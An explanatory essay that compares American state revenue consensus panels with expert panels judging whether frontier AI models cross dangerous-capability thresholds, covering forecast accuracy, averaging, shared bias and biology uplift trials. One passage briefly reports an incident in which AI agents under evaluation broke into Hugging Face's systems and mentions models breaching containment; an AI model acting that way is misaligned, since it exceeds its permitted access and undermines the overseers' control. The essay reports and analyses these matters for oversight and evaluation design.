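# Designing expert consensus panels to assess frontier AI risk

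## State revenue panels and the judgments AI panels are asked to make

An expert consensus panel is a group of specialists who study one question and agree on one answer for others to use. American states have relied on such panels for decades to forecast their tax revenue. Governments, regulators and AI companies have more recently begun to gather experts to judge how dangerous the most capable AI systems are, and nobody has settled how those groups should work. Anyone can check the state panels' long record, because each forecast is a number and the state knows within a year or two how much money came in.

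### How a state gets its revenue forecast

Nearly every American state must balance its budget, so legislators need a revenue forecast before they decide what to spend. A forecast of growth allows new spending or tax cuts, while a forecast of decline calls for spending cuts or tax increases. According to the Volcker Alliance's *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, these stakes can tempt politicians to skew the forecast toward the budget they already want. Dadayan (2024) calculates in *Beyond the Crystal Ball*, an Urban Institute study of all fifty states, that a forecast error of three percentage points in California comes to more than $6 billion.

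Forecasters also have to work well ahead. Alabama prepares its forecast about 39 weeks before its fiscal year begins on October 1. Twenty states budget for two years at a time, so their forecasters have to predict revenue even further ahead.

Once the year closes, anyone can calculate the forecast error, which is actual revenue minus forecast revenue, as a percentage of actual revenue. A state that forecasts $9.7 billion and collects $10 billion has an error of plus 3 percent. A positive error means the state underestimated revenue. Dadayan notes that state forecasters tend to underestimate on purpose because they think a shortfall does more damage than a surplus.

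States divide revenue forecasting in three main ways. Ten leave it to the executive branch alone. In Minnesota, one of the ten, a state economist inside the Department of Management and Budget prepares the estimates twice a year, according to CSG Midwest's *How states adopt revenue estimates* (2021). In twelve other states, the executive and the legislature each prepare a forecast. Colorado's legislators, through their Joint Budget Committee, choose between a forecast from the governor's planning office and one from the legislature's staff. In California, the choice results from budget negotiations, and the state has historically used the forecast from the governor's Department of Finance.

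The remaining 28 states use some form of consensus. The National Association of State Budget Officers (NASBO), the professional body for state budget officials, defines a consensus forecast as a revenue projection agreed on by an official forecasting group that represents both the executive and legislative branches. *Improving State Revenue Forecasting*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, uses that definition and gives the usual argument for consensus, which is mostly about trust. Rival forecasts can delay the budget while the branches argue over whose is more accurate, and a branch that had no part in making a forecast has less reason to trust it. The Tax Policy Center, a joint venture of the Urban Institute and the Brookings Institution, cites a case study of Indiana which suggested that accuracy mattered less than whether everyone who had to use the estimate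 accepted it. It is less settled whether consensus also makes forecasts more accurate.

States' processes for reaching a consensus revenue forecast vary widely. CSG Midwest describes a version in which three agencies each build a forecast, compare them, listen to outside experts and agree on a joint one. Massachusetts holds annual hearings where leaders from the executive budget agency and both legislative chambers take testimony from economists and adjust the projection. Virginia splits the job between a staff group that looks at methods and a political group that reviews the result, according to Emily Franklin, who compared five states from Maryland to Georgia. In North Carolina, the lead economists of the two branches meet and informally agree on a number. New York has a consensus forecast, but each branch also prepares its own.

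### Why nobody agrees on the number of consensus states

The figure of 28 comes from Dadayan's survey of state officials, which ran from May to July 2023. Forty-four executive officials and 28 legislative officials replied, covering every state except Michigan, and Dadayan filled gaps from the states' websites. Of the 28 states, 22 have a consensus group with a formal name, and the other six have an informal process for reaching agreement. Officials in Missouri, one of the six, said that no rule requires a consensus forecast, but that "all efforts are made to come to an agreement."

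*State Budget Cycles and Processes* (Kerns and Scarboro, 2023), a presentation by NASBO's executive director and a policy consultant, also reported 28, without separating formal from informal. The Tax Policy Center counted 25 consensus states in 2015 and 31 states with a formal revenue estimating group. The second count can be higher because a governor can have a formal group in which the legislature takes no part.

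Some of the disagreement comes from the date of the count, some from the question asked, and the rest from states that fit no category well. NASBO's definition calls for an official group, so a strict reading excludes the six informal states. That reading also makes Nevada difficult to classify, because the governor appoints all five private-sector experts on its Economic Forum, and it is hard to say that they represent the legislature. Dadayan nevertheless classifies Nevada as a consensus state. Dadayan's table lists Colorado as having separate forecasts, but the text describes its two offices as preparing forecasts jointly.

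The number 22 is more useful for learning about panels, because two economists who agree on a figure by phone may do a good job but have no membership rules or voting procedure to study.

### Frontier AI and capability thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their developers and regulators worry in particular about dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. In response, several developers set capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous capability, fixed in advance, at which extra safeguards or limits on release apply.

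Those limits can shape a product. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users. Organizations with a beneficial use in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes more than test scores, because the threshold describes what people could do in the world with the model's help, and the tests measure something narrower. The system card (a document of test results and safety findings) that Anthropic published in September 2026 for an earlier version, Claude Mythos 5.1, illustrates this gap.

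Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test relevant to this threshold and decided beforehand which results it would consider notable.

- On two long virology tasks, where anything above 0.80 was notable, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87.
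- On a set of virology questions that include images, where human experts averaged 0.221, it scored 0.58.
- On designing DNA fragments that slip past the screening used by gene synthesis companies, it met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. Even the lower level of concern called for all ten.

Results were therefore above the threshold on two kinds of test and well below it on a third. Anthropic also increasingly doubts that the DNA test is informative about designs that would work in a laboratory, and intends to retire it. The company concluded that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model passes CB-1, but treated the model as if it had passed and applied the matching safeguards.

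The higher threshold, CB-2, is even harder to tie to a score. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team developing a novel weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic asked experts in the relevant fields to work with the model on catastrophic scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it 0. If we treat those ratings as 3, 3 and 0, their average is 2 and their median is 3, so the choice of aggregation rule (the procedure for combining several judgments into one finding) changes the result by a full point.

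A separate exercise, run by Frontier Design Group with Anthropic, produced more worrying evidence. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that generalists had largely closed the expertise gap in this scenario, though specialists kept a modest edge in spotting technical problems.

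Anthropic decided that the model does not cross CB-2, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It could also point out that no expert has yet rated any of its models at 4. It still restricted access to sensitive biology capabilities, as it had for the previous model. That may well be the right call. But the ratings and the crop exercise support different conclusions, and another group of sensible people could have weighed them differently.

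In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's system card, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the same finding on CB-2 but objects to how the company reaches it. The numbers had gone up again. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, but no team's plan had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold.

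Putting a number in the criterion helps only somewhat. Anthropic has another threshold for models that could dramatically accelerate research in sensitive fields, including AI. It found Mythos 5.1 below that threshold for two reasons, one of which was that it had not observed a sustained doubling, attributable to AI, in the pace of its own AI progress. When the company reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz disagreed. He cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, just under a doubling, and possibly by as much as 3 times, which is well over it.

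### Who gives collective judgments on AI risk today

Expert bodies on AI risk have multiplied, and they do different jobs. The widest in scope is the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members the General Assembly appointed to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Its first thematic brief examined a summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel reported that stopping the incident gave no assurance of reliable human control over AI agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control. The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings.

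The International AI Safety Report is an older effort that began with the governments at the 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, who had full discretion over the content. Governments and international bodies nominate people to an advisory panel, but that panel gives only technical feedback (International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update*, 2025).

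The European Union has a body closer to enforcement. In *AI scientific panel*, the European Commission describes 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on general-purpose models and alert it to systemic risks. The Commission appointed the panel's members in June 2026. It reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* that by the panel's first in-person meeting, on November 23, the panel had contributed to the questions the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about models breaching containment.

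Companies convene their own experts, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. Researchers also survey specialists, usually by asking each for the probability of some event and publishing a summary of the answers.

| Kind of body | Example | What its members are asked | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental | UN scientific panel | What does the evidence show about AI's opportunities, risks and impacts? | Preliminary report in July, first brief in September; first full report due in 2027 |
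| Intergovernmental | International AI Safety Report | What is known about the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI? | Latest full report published in February 2026 |
| Regulatory | EU AI Act scientific panel | Which models pose systemic risks, and how should the AI Office evaluate and classify them? | Still scoping its first work on evaluations, weapons risks and loss of control |
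| Company | Anthropic's expert reviewers | How much does this model help with a catastrophic scenario, and how feasible is the result? | Reviews continue; latest model released in November 2026 |
| Research survey | Surveys of AI specialists and forecasters | How likely is a stated event by a stated date? | Varies; researchers run these study by study |

None of these is an AI equivalent of a state revenue panel. The UN panel and the Safety Report review evidence across a whole field. Anthropic's reviewers judge a particular model, but each works individually, and the company draws the conclusion. The EU panel comes closest because a regulator can act on its advice about a specific model, but its published remit does not include declaring that a model has crossed a threshold.

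### How far the comparison holds

Both kinds of panel work among people who have a stake in the answer. A governor who has promised a tax cut would like a high revenue forecast, and a developer with a finished model would like to hear that it falls below the threshold. Consensus states require rivals to agree on a forecast, and the legislature usually has its own economists, who can challenge the governor's. An AI developer has no such counterpart. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house and made the decision itself, though outside evaluators contributed to its determinations.

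State forecasters and Anthropic also both lean toward caution. Forecasters would rather underestimate revenue, and Anthropic treats a model as dangerous when it can't tell whether it is. When revenue repeatedly exceeds the forecast, legislators can see that forecasters were too cautious and complain, but too much caution about an AI model leaves no comparable evidence.

AI panels get plenty of repetition. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, a faster pace than most states keep with their one to three forecast updates a year. But the questions put to AI panels keep changing, while states have forecast the same few taxes for a very long time. NASBO's figures on forecasts and collections run from 1990 to 2023. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, lists updated thresholds for both novel weapons and automated AI research since the previous edition.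 An expert who judged well under the old wording may not judge well under the new one.

The largest difference is that a revenue panel can compare its forecast with what the state collected by the end of the fiscal year, although a tax change midyear complicates the comparison. A panel judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold often has no outcome to check against. If a developer releases a model with safeguards and no attack follows, the model may never have been able to help an attacker much, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. The UN panel warned in July that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it, which is close to literally true for biological weapons. Some smaller questions do get answered, such as how a group of novices performs in a controlled trial with the model, and the record of revenue panels is most instructive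 for these.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check in the meantime. Most states publish their revenue forecasts and updates, although California keeps its October forecast internal, as Pennsylvania does its monthly revisions. A full account of how a model helped to design a pathogen would be dangerous to publish, and developers also have commercial secrets to protect. Anthropic's public risk report is redacted, and the EU's panel members each sign a declaration of confidentiality. An economist who doubts the governor's forecast can build another from public data, but an outside biologist who doubts Anthropic's finding on CB-2 usually has little more than the published scores and summaries to work from.

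## Whether consensus panels forecast more accurately

Some states hope that consensus will make their forecasts more accurate as well as more trusted. Several researchers have tested whether it improves accuracy. One found a modest gain, but the comparison that accounted most carefully for forecast difficulty found none.

This research measures forecast error in two ways. Absolute error ignores the sign, so a forecast 4 percent too high counts the same as one 4 percent too low. Signed error keeps the sign, so its average shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If a state's forecast is 8 percent too high one year and 8 percent too low the next, its average signed error is zero, but its average absolute error is 8 percent.

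### Comparing states with and without consensus

The most favorable result is from a 2004 study by Voorhees. Boyd and Dadayan (2014), in *State Tax Revenue Forecasting Accuracy*, a report for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, describe how Voorhees surveyed forecasters in 44 states and compared their arrangements with forecast errors from fiscal years 1989 to 1998. Voorhees placed each state on a scale of six steps, from least to most consensus:

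1. One executive agency makes the forecast.
2. One legislative agency makes it.
3. The executive and the legislature each make their own.
4. Several executive agencies agree on one.
5. Executive and legislative agencies agree on one.
6. An independent conference agrees on one.

Each step up the scale was associated with a forecast error about 0.11 standard errors lower. A state at the top would therefore have a forecast error a little over half a standard error lower than a state at the bottom. Standard errors do not convert directly into percentage points of revenue.

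On this scale, moving forecasting from an executive agency to a legislative one counts as a step toward consensus, although one office still does all the work. A state with two rival forecasts also scores higher than a state with one, so part of the gain in accuracy could come from having a second forecast rather than from agreement. For AI panels, Voorhees's result is therefore a stronger reason to have more than one institution assess a model than to make them agree.

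Qiao (2008) used a simpler test: whether a state's forecast came within 5 percent of actual revenue. According to Boyd and Dadayan, 11 of 27 consensus states passed in all three fiscal years from 2002 to 2004, and only one failed every year. The other 15 had mixed records, and Boyd and Dadayan give no matching count for states without consensus. Revenue was also hard to forecast in this period, with twelve states missing by 10 percent or more in 2002. The 5 percent cutoff also discards information, since an error of 4.9 percent passes while errors of 5.1 and 20 percent both fail. Qiao thought consensus helped, but also named tax structure, economic stability and how far ahead the state forecasts as factors. An AI panel that published a similar success rate would have to show how often the developer's own staff passed the same test.

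### Measuring how hard a forecast was

Some kinds of revenue are harder to predict than others, so comparing states by their raw forecast errors is unfair. From 1987 to 2013, the median absolute error was 2.3 percent for sales taxes, 4.4 percent for personal income taxes and 11.8 percent for corporate income taxes. A state that depends on sales tax will appear to forecast better than Alaska, which depends on oil, even if its forecasters are no more skilled.

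Boyd and Dadayan measure how hard a year was to forecast by the error of a naive forecast, which comes from a simple mechanical rule. To forecast Massachusetts's income tax for 1998, for example, the rule takes the collections from 1988 to 1997, gives more weight to recent years, and extends the trend by one year. If the result is far from what the state collected, they treat that year's forecast as a hard one. They repeated this for every state, tax and year, which took about 5,000 separate models.

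The rule uses only past collections of the same tax, so it cannot account for a coming recession. State forecasters talk to economists and read the news, and from 1987 to 2013 their forecasts were generally more accurate than the rule's. But their errors rose and fell with the rule's errors, which suggests that the rule's errors are a fairly good indicator of which years were hard to forecast.

Boyd and Dadayan then compared states' forecasting arrangements, using a classification that Rose and Smith published in 2011. For 1987 to 2007, the median absolute error was 3.4 percent in consensus states and 3.5 percent in the others. States that used expert forecasts did slightly worse than those that did not, with errors of 3.7 percent and 3.3 percent. These figures do not adjust for how hard each state's forecasts were to make. When Boyd and Dadayan added the naive forecast's error and several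 economic measures to a statistical model, no arrangement had a significant effect on accuracy. They repeated the analysis with classifications from their own survey and again found no significant effect.

The data were good enough to show that forecasts for the second year of a two-year budget were 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points less accurate, so an effect of that size from consensus would have had a fair chance of showing up. Noise in the data could have hidden a smaller effect, but it is hard to say how much smaller because Boyd and Dadayan do not publish the size of their estimates.

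An AI panel could still add something to a developer's own judgment. The states without consensus also use professional forecasters, whose errors soon become public, while a developer that assesses its own model faces no check that strict. But the result does rule out promising better accuracy merely because the members of a panel have agreed.

A naive forecast is a useful baseline for a panel. Before the panel predicts how the next model will score on a virology test, someone can extrapolate the trend in earlier models' scores. If the panel's prediction is no more accurate than the extrapolation, its expertise is adding little to that question. There is no such trend to extrapolate when the question is whether a model could replace a world-leading specialist.

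### Other national comparisons

Krause, Lewis and Douglas (2012), in *Politics Can Limit Policy Opportunism in Fiscal Institutions*, studied 1,097 annual forecasts from all fifty states. They measured signed error, not accuracy, because they were interested in political pressure. Franklin (2017), in *Revenue Forecasting Practices*, studied accuracy over a much shorter period.

| Study | Fiscal years | Measure | Consensus states | Other states |
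|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd and Dadayan | 1987–2007 | Median absolute error | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Krause and colleagues | 1987–2008 | Average signed error | 2.81% | Executive 2.93%, legislative 2.27% |
| Franklin | 2015–2017 | Median absolute error | 2.5% | Executive 4.0%, separate forecasts 2.1% |

In Franklin's figures, consensus states had smaller errors than states where the executive forecasts alone, but states with separate forecasts did best, and Franklin saw no apparent relationship between consensus and accuracy. The comparison includes only nine executive states, and a single state can distort the averages. Wyoming, a consensus state, overestimated its fiscal 2016 revenue by 77 percent of what it collected. Without Wyoming, the consensus states' mean absolute error falls from 3.6 to about 2.5 percent. A later version of the work, *State Revenue Forecasting Practices* (Franklin, Bourdeaux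 and Hathaway 2019), urges caution in comparing errors across states because states put different taxes into their general funds.

The most striking differences Krause and colleagues report are among governors. In states where the executive makes the forecast, it was too low by an average of 5.03 percent when the governor faced no term limit and 1.43 percent when the governor was in a final term. Governors who expect to still be in office when a shortfall comes seem to want a cushion against it. These are raw averages, but the gap between them is far wider than the gap between consensus and executive states. Someone designing an AI panel should probably worry at least as much about what each member stands to lose from a wrong answer as about whether the panel must reach consensus.

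### Whether Michigan's consensus beat its agencies

Comparing a panel's estimates with those of its own members avoids the differences between states. Michigan looks ideal for this because the House Fiscal Agency, the Senate Fiscal Agency and the Treasury each make an estimate and then agree on one. IPPSR's *Michigan Sees Advantage from Consensus Revenue Projections*, from a policy institute at Michigan State University, covers fiscal years 2004 to 2015 and strongly favors consensus. The January consensus estimates of the state's General Fund revenue were off by an average of 6 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for the House Fiscal Agency, 8.4 percent for the Senate Fiscal Agency and 13.8 percent for the Treasury.

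These large differences probably overstate the consensus's advantage. IPPSR does not say whether the agencies finished their estimates at the same time as the consensus. Timing matters a great deal in Michigan, where the average miss of the consensus estimate fell from $494 million in January to $309 million in May. If the agencies' figures are older, the consensus had the benefit of later information.

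The estimates also cover different years. The House has four fewer estimates than the others in one set of figures, and several of the Senate's January estimates are missing. These gaps may explain why the Senate's average error appears to rise from 8.4 percent in January to 11.5 percent in May, when forecasters had more information and should have been more accurate.

The signed errors are suspicious too. Revenue came in 3 percent above the May consensus on average, while the House underestimated by 3.9 percent and the Senate and administration by more than 7 percent. A compromise among three forecasts could beat all of them on this measure only if it was consistently close to or above the most optimistic one. Different dates or missing years are a simpler explanation.

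An AI panel can easily test whether its meeting improves on what the members already thought. Each member would record a judgment on the same evidence, on the same day, before the panel meets. Once the answer is known, anyone can compare those judgments with the panel's conclusion.

Even clean data from Michigan would not show whether reaching consensus improves accuracy more than averaging does, because a simple average of the three estimates would probably also have beaten most of the agencies.

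### Why combining forecasts works

Suppose a state collects $10 billion in revenue. One office had forecast $9.6 billion, which was 4 percent too low, and another had forecast $10.2 billion, which was 2 percent too high, so the average miss was 3 percent. The average of the two forecasts is $9.9 billion, which misses by only 1 percent because the errors partly cancel.

If the second office had instead forecast $9.8 billion, both forecasts would have been too low, and their average, $9.7 billion, would have missed by 3 percent, the same as the typical office. The error of an average forecast is never larger than its members' typical error, and it is smaller when some members forecast too high and others too low. It can be larger than the best member's error, but nobody knows in advance which member will be best.

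Strong evidence from practice supports combining forecasts. Boyd and Dadayan, who found little evidence for consensus, call this evidence "overwhelming." They cite reviews of economic and business forecasting in which even simple combinations reduced both average and extreme errors.

*A Composite Approach to Forecasting State Government Revenues* combined two projections of Idaho's sales tax revenue, one from an econometric model and one from past revenue from the tax. The combined forecast outperformed both and was more precise than the forecasts the executive branch adopted from 1982 through 1985. This evidence covers only one tax in one small state over a few years.

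*Political and organizational influences on the accuracy of forecasting state government revenues* (1989) drew on three surveys of state governments. Forecasts were more accurate where competing agencies made independent forecasts, and more accurate still where the state had a formal procedure for combining them. They were less accurate where states used outside expert advisors. This last finding is a concern for AI panels, which consist largely of outside experts, although the explanation may be that states call in advisors when their revenue is hard to predict.

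The arithmetic of averaging applies to any question with a true numerical answer, such as what share of novices will complete a laboratory task with a model's help. Reviewers' ratings of a model's helpfulness cannot be checked against an outcome. Averaging them may still be sensible, but the record of economic forecasting is not evidence that it makes them more accurate.

### Deliberation against a plain average

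Nebraska's forecasting process comes close to a direct test. Two agencies, each from a different branch of government, each give a nine-member advisory board two forecasts. The board questions the agencies, discusses the economy and settles on its own figures. Dearmont's *Forecast Accuracy by Tax Category* compares the state's certified forecasts, which start from the board's figures, with the plain average of the four agency forecasts. The table shows the total absolute error over the 18 fiscal years from 1990 to 2007.

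| Revenue | Certified board forecast, total miss | Average of agency forecasts, total miss |
|---|---|---|
| All net revenue | $1,579 million | $1,555 million |
| Sales and use tax | $346 million | $328 million |
| Individual income tax | $1,105 million | $1,109 million |
| Corporate income tax | $306 million | $320 million |
| Miscellaneous | $250 million | $269 million |

On total revenue, the average was more accurate by about $1.3 million a year, which is trivial for a state that was collecting more than $3 billion by the end of the period. The board did worse on the sales tax, which has the steadiest base, and better on the other three categories. Discussion may help most where the statistical models are weakest. Dearmont called the results very preliminary, and a difference this small over 18 years could easily be luck.

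Staff adjust the certified forecast for new tax laws after the board has finished, so Dearmont also tested the October forecasts, which need no such adjustment. The four-forecast average was again slightly more accurate than the board on total revenue and less accurate on the same three categories. The average of the Department of Revenue's two October forecasts, leaving out the legislature's, was more accurate than both the board and the four-forecast average. Dearmont works for that department, but the larger problem is that the state could not have known beforehand which agency to trust.

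Florida's revenue panel forecast about as accurately as its members did. The governor's office, the legislature and the Department of Revenue each bring estimates to a conference, whose four principals must all agree on the forecast. *Florida's Revenue Estimating Conference* scored forecasts for all taxes together from November 1996 through March 2004, giving higher scores to forecasts closer to actual revenue. The conference's average score was 67.4, compared with 68.3 for the governor's office, 66.6 for the Department of Revenue and 64.9 for the legislature. The differences were not statistically significant.

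In the two states with the cleanest comparisons, expert discussion produced roughly what a simple average of forecasts would have. This is not much of a criticism of the panels, because the branches of government probably would not have accepted a calculated average. It is a reason for an AI panel to record the average of its members' forecasts before discussion starts. When a question is later resolved, the panel can compare that average with its consensus forecast to see whether discussion helped.

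### Why consensus does not gain as much as averaging

Loose definitions of consensus are part of the explanation. Florida's conference and North Carolina's informal agreement between two economists both count as consensus, and a study that groups them together will tend to miss the strengths of each. Even officials in the same state sometimes disagree about whether it has a formal forecasting group. In Boyd and Dadayan's survey, 15 of 46 legislative officials said that their state had none, compared with nine of 45 executive officials. But definitions cannot be the full explanation, because Nebraska and Florida each have a panel with known procedures, and neither panel's forecasts were clearly more accurate than the forecasts that went into them.

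States may also have adopted consensus for reasons that hide its benefits. If a state turns to a panel after a run of bad forecasts, or because its revenue is volatile, its panel starts with a harder job. Comparing panels with a naive forecast corrects for volatile revenue, but not for poor data or a weak forecasting staff. Some states without consensus may also get part of its benefit, because they have two independent forecasts and the 1989 surveys suggest that competing forecasts are associated with better accuracy even without consensus. These problems do not affect the Nebraska and Florida comparisons, where researchers compared each panel with its own members.

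Bargaining need not end at the average of the members' forecasts. Suppose three members forecast tax revenue of $9.6 billion, $9.8 billion and $10.3 billion, and all must agree on one number. The average is $9.9 billion. If the most cautious member refuses to go above $9.7 billion, the others may give in so that the budget can move forward. A more stubborn optimist could instead push the number above the average. In either case, the final number depends partly on patience and rank, which have nothing to do with tax revenue. Bargaining also takes time, and older forecasts are less accurate.

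On the other hand, discussion lets panel members share information, which is not possible when their separate forecasts are simply averaged. Spreen and Martinez Guzman (2022) examined forecasts after the 2017 federal tax law upset the usual patterns, in *Information sharing and state revenue forecasting performance*. States that shared information forecast their corporate income tax more accurately than states that did not. Nebraska's board also did relatively well on this tax. This evidence is suggestive at most, because states that share information may be better run in other ways.

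There is also little evidence that bargaining causes error. Krause and colleagues found that consensus groups usually agree unanimously or nearly so, yet their forecasts were about as cautious as those of executive agencies. If the most cautious member regularly got their way, the groups' forecasts would probably be lower. Krause and Douglas argued in 2013 that the size and diversity of the group may also matter.

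The designer of an AI panel can keep the useful part of the meeting, where members share what they know about a model's test results, without making them bargain over a single number. For instance, a member could tell the others that a score came from a flawed test.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Averaging and discussion both fail if the whole group is wrong in the same direction. In Nebraska, the board overestimated fiscal 2002 revenue by $266.3 million, and the agency average overestimated it by $266.6 million. In fiscal 2007, both underestimated it by more than $190 million. Dearmont notes that the agencies used the same national economic forecasts, so there was little independent error for averaging to cancel.

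The same thing happened across the country after the pandemic. Dadayan found a median forecast error of minus 1.1 percent in fiscal 2020, the year COVID-19 arrived. The error then jumped to 11.1 percent in 2021 and 19.7 percent in 2022, before falling to 8.5 percent in 2023. An error of 19.7 percent means that a state expected about $80 of every $100 it collected. Federal stimulus, inflation, a strong stock market and heavy spending on taxable goods pushed revenue up. Nearly every state forecast too low in 2021 and 2022, so states with consensus panels clearly did too. Dadayan does not break down the errors by type of panel, so those states may have done a little better or worse than the rest.

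State forecasters also did somewhat worse in 2021 and 2022 than a naive forecast that made no allowance for the pandemic. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the naive forecast uses the whole of the previous year's revenue, and many states have to finish their forecasts before that year ends.

Part of the problem was that states feed common national forecasts into their own models. National forecasters expected the economy to grow by 4.0 percent in 2021, and it grew by 5.8 percent. Voorhees (2006) had already raised this concern in *Consistent underestimation bias, the asymmetrical loss function, and homogeneous sources of bias*. As more states came to use national forecasting firms, the spread in their forecast errors narrowed, which is what one would expect if the states were making the same mistakes.

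Panels on AI risk are at least as exposed as other panels to correlated errors, which are mistakes that members tend to make together. Reviewers of a new model often read the same system card and see the same test results. If the testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, every reviewer will probably underestimate it, however eminent and independent they are. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among reviewers who relied on different tests.

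The pandemic years are arguably a better guide to AI than the calm years before them, since AI panels have to judge systems whose abilities are new. From 2013 to 2019, the median state error never exceeded 4.1 percent in either direction, because the economy mostly behaved as it had before.

### The habit of underestimating

States tended to underestimate revenue long before the pandemic. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Errors in State Revenue Estimates Growing in Size and Frequency* (2011) reported that the typical state did so in 16 of 23 years. Boyd and Dadayan found that 45 states had a positive median error from 1987 to 2013, meaning that revenue came in above the forecast.

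Boyd and Dadayan found that forecasters mostly underestimated revenue, while the errors of a naive, mechanical forecast clustered around zero. This is good evidence against the explanation that revenue simply grew faster than anyone could reasonably expect. Forecasters also became more likely to underestimate when revenue was hard to predict, and the naive forecast did not, which looks like people adding a safety margin. However, a strict statistical test confirmed bias in only eight individual states, so the pattern is much clearer for the country than for most states.

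Williams and Ononchie (2014) also found some evidence that forecasters use low estimates as a hedge against uncertainty, but they saw an opposing pressure to find money for the services people want. Consensus does not seem to remove the hedge. The John Locke Foundation reported that six of seven North Carolina consensus forecasts made more than two years ahead were too low, and that the seven underestimated by 6.2 percent on average. The foundation was arguing for tax cuts at the time, and seven forecasts is a small sample.

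Sometimes a state's published forecast reflects its budget goals more than its expectations. Franklin quotes an assessment that the estimate in Georgia, an executive state, reflected "the amount that the Governor wants to spend." Georgia was rebuilding its reserves, and a low estimate helped. Virginia, a consensus state, used an inaccurate forecast to gain access to $705 million from its rainy day fund. Such errors reflect policy as well as forecasting skill, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences between states.

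Experts on dangerous capabilities may well add their own safety margin to their estimates. Averaging will not remove a margin that every member has added, and adding margins at several stages can make the final judgment much more cautious than anyone intended. It would be better to ask members for their best estimates and decide separately how much caution to apply. Otherwise, a developer or regulator who hears that a model is "probably above the threshold" cannot tell whether the panel believes it or is just being careful.

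## Writing questions that can be scored

A panel that calls an AI model dangerous may never learn whether it was right, whereas a revenue forecaster who adds a safety margin to an estimate learns within about a year how large the margin was. Organizers can reduce this problem by asking about things that someone can later observe, although some of what matters most will remain unobservable.

### Turning a vague worry into a forecast

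Two biologists with the same views about a model can still give different answers to "Is this model dangerous?" One may be thinking of an amateur in a garage and the other of a state laboratory. They may also differ on whether to count help that a search engine would have given. The organizer has to settle five points before a probability can mean the same thing to everyone.

| Point to settle | Choice in this example | Confusion it prevents |
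|---|---|---|
| Actor | Adults with no laboratory training | Members picture attackers with very different skills |
| Task | Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus | Members mix up answering questions with doing laboratory work |
| Comparison | Similar people with the internet but no AI model | Members credit the model with help that was already available |
| Time limit | Eight weeks in the laboratory, with results published by the end of 2027 | Members assume different amounts of practice, or the question never closes |
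| Probability | A number from 0 to 100 percent | "Likely" means 55 percent to one member and 90 percent to another |

The question then becomes, "What is the probability that, in a randomized trial published by the end of 2027, the share of novices who complete all three tasks within eight weeks will be at least 10 percentage points higher with this model than with the internet alone?"

The comparison is the part of a question that people most often leave out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. It recommends testing people without the model, people with it, and the model by itself. Testing the model by itself shows whether people using it contribute anything or merely pass on its answers.

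Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as a ratio, so 1 means no help and 5 means people do five times as well. Ratios are easy to compare across tasks but can mislead when few people succeed. If one novice in 76 succeeds without the model and three in 77 succeed with it, the ratio is about 3, although only two more people succeeded. If nobody succeeds without the model and someone does with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible. The example question avoids the problem by asking for a difference in percentage points.

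The organizer also needs resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding the answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) contains detailed instructions for writing them, which call for the exact conditions, the date, the source that will settle the matter and how precise an answer should be, without hints. A question that depends on a trial also needs a rule for what happens if nobody completes it.

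### What one trial settled

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial much like this one in 2025. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers recalled that before the trial, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether this skill would help a beginner at a laboratory bench.

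Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with language models or a group with only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). For this trial, the answer to the example question would have been no.

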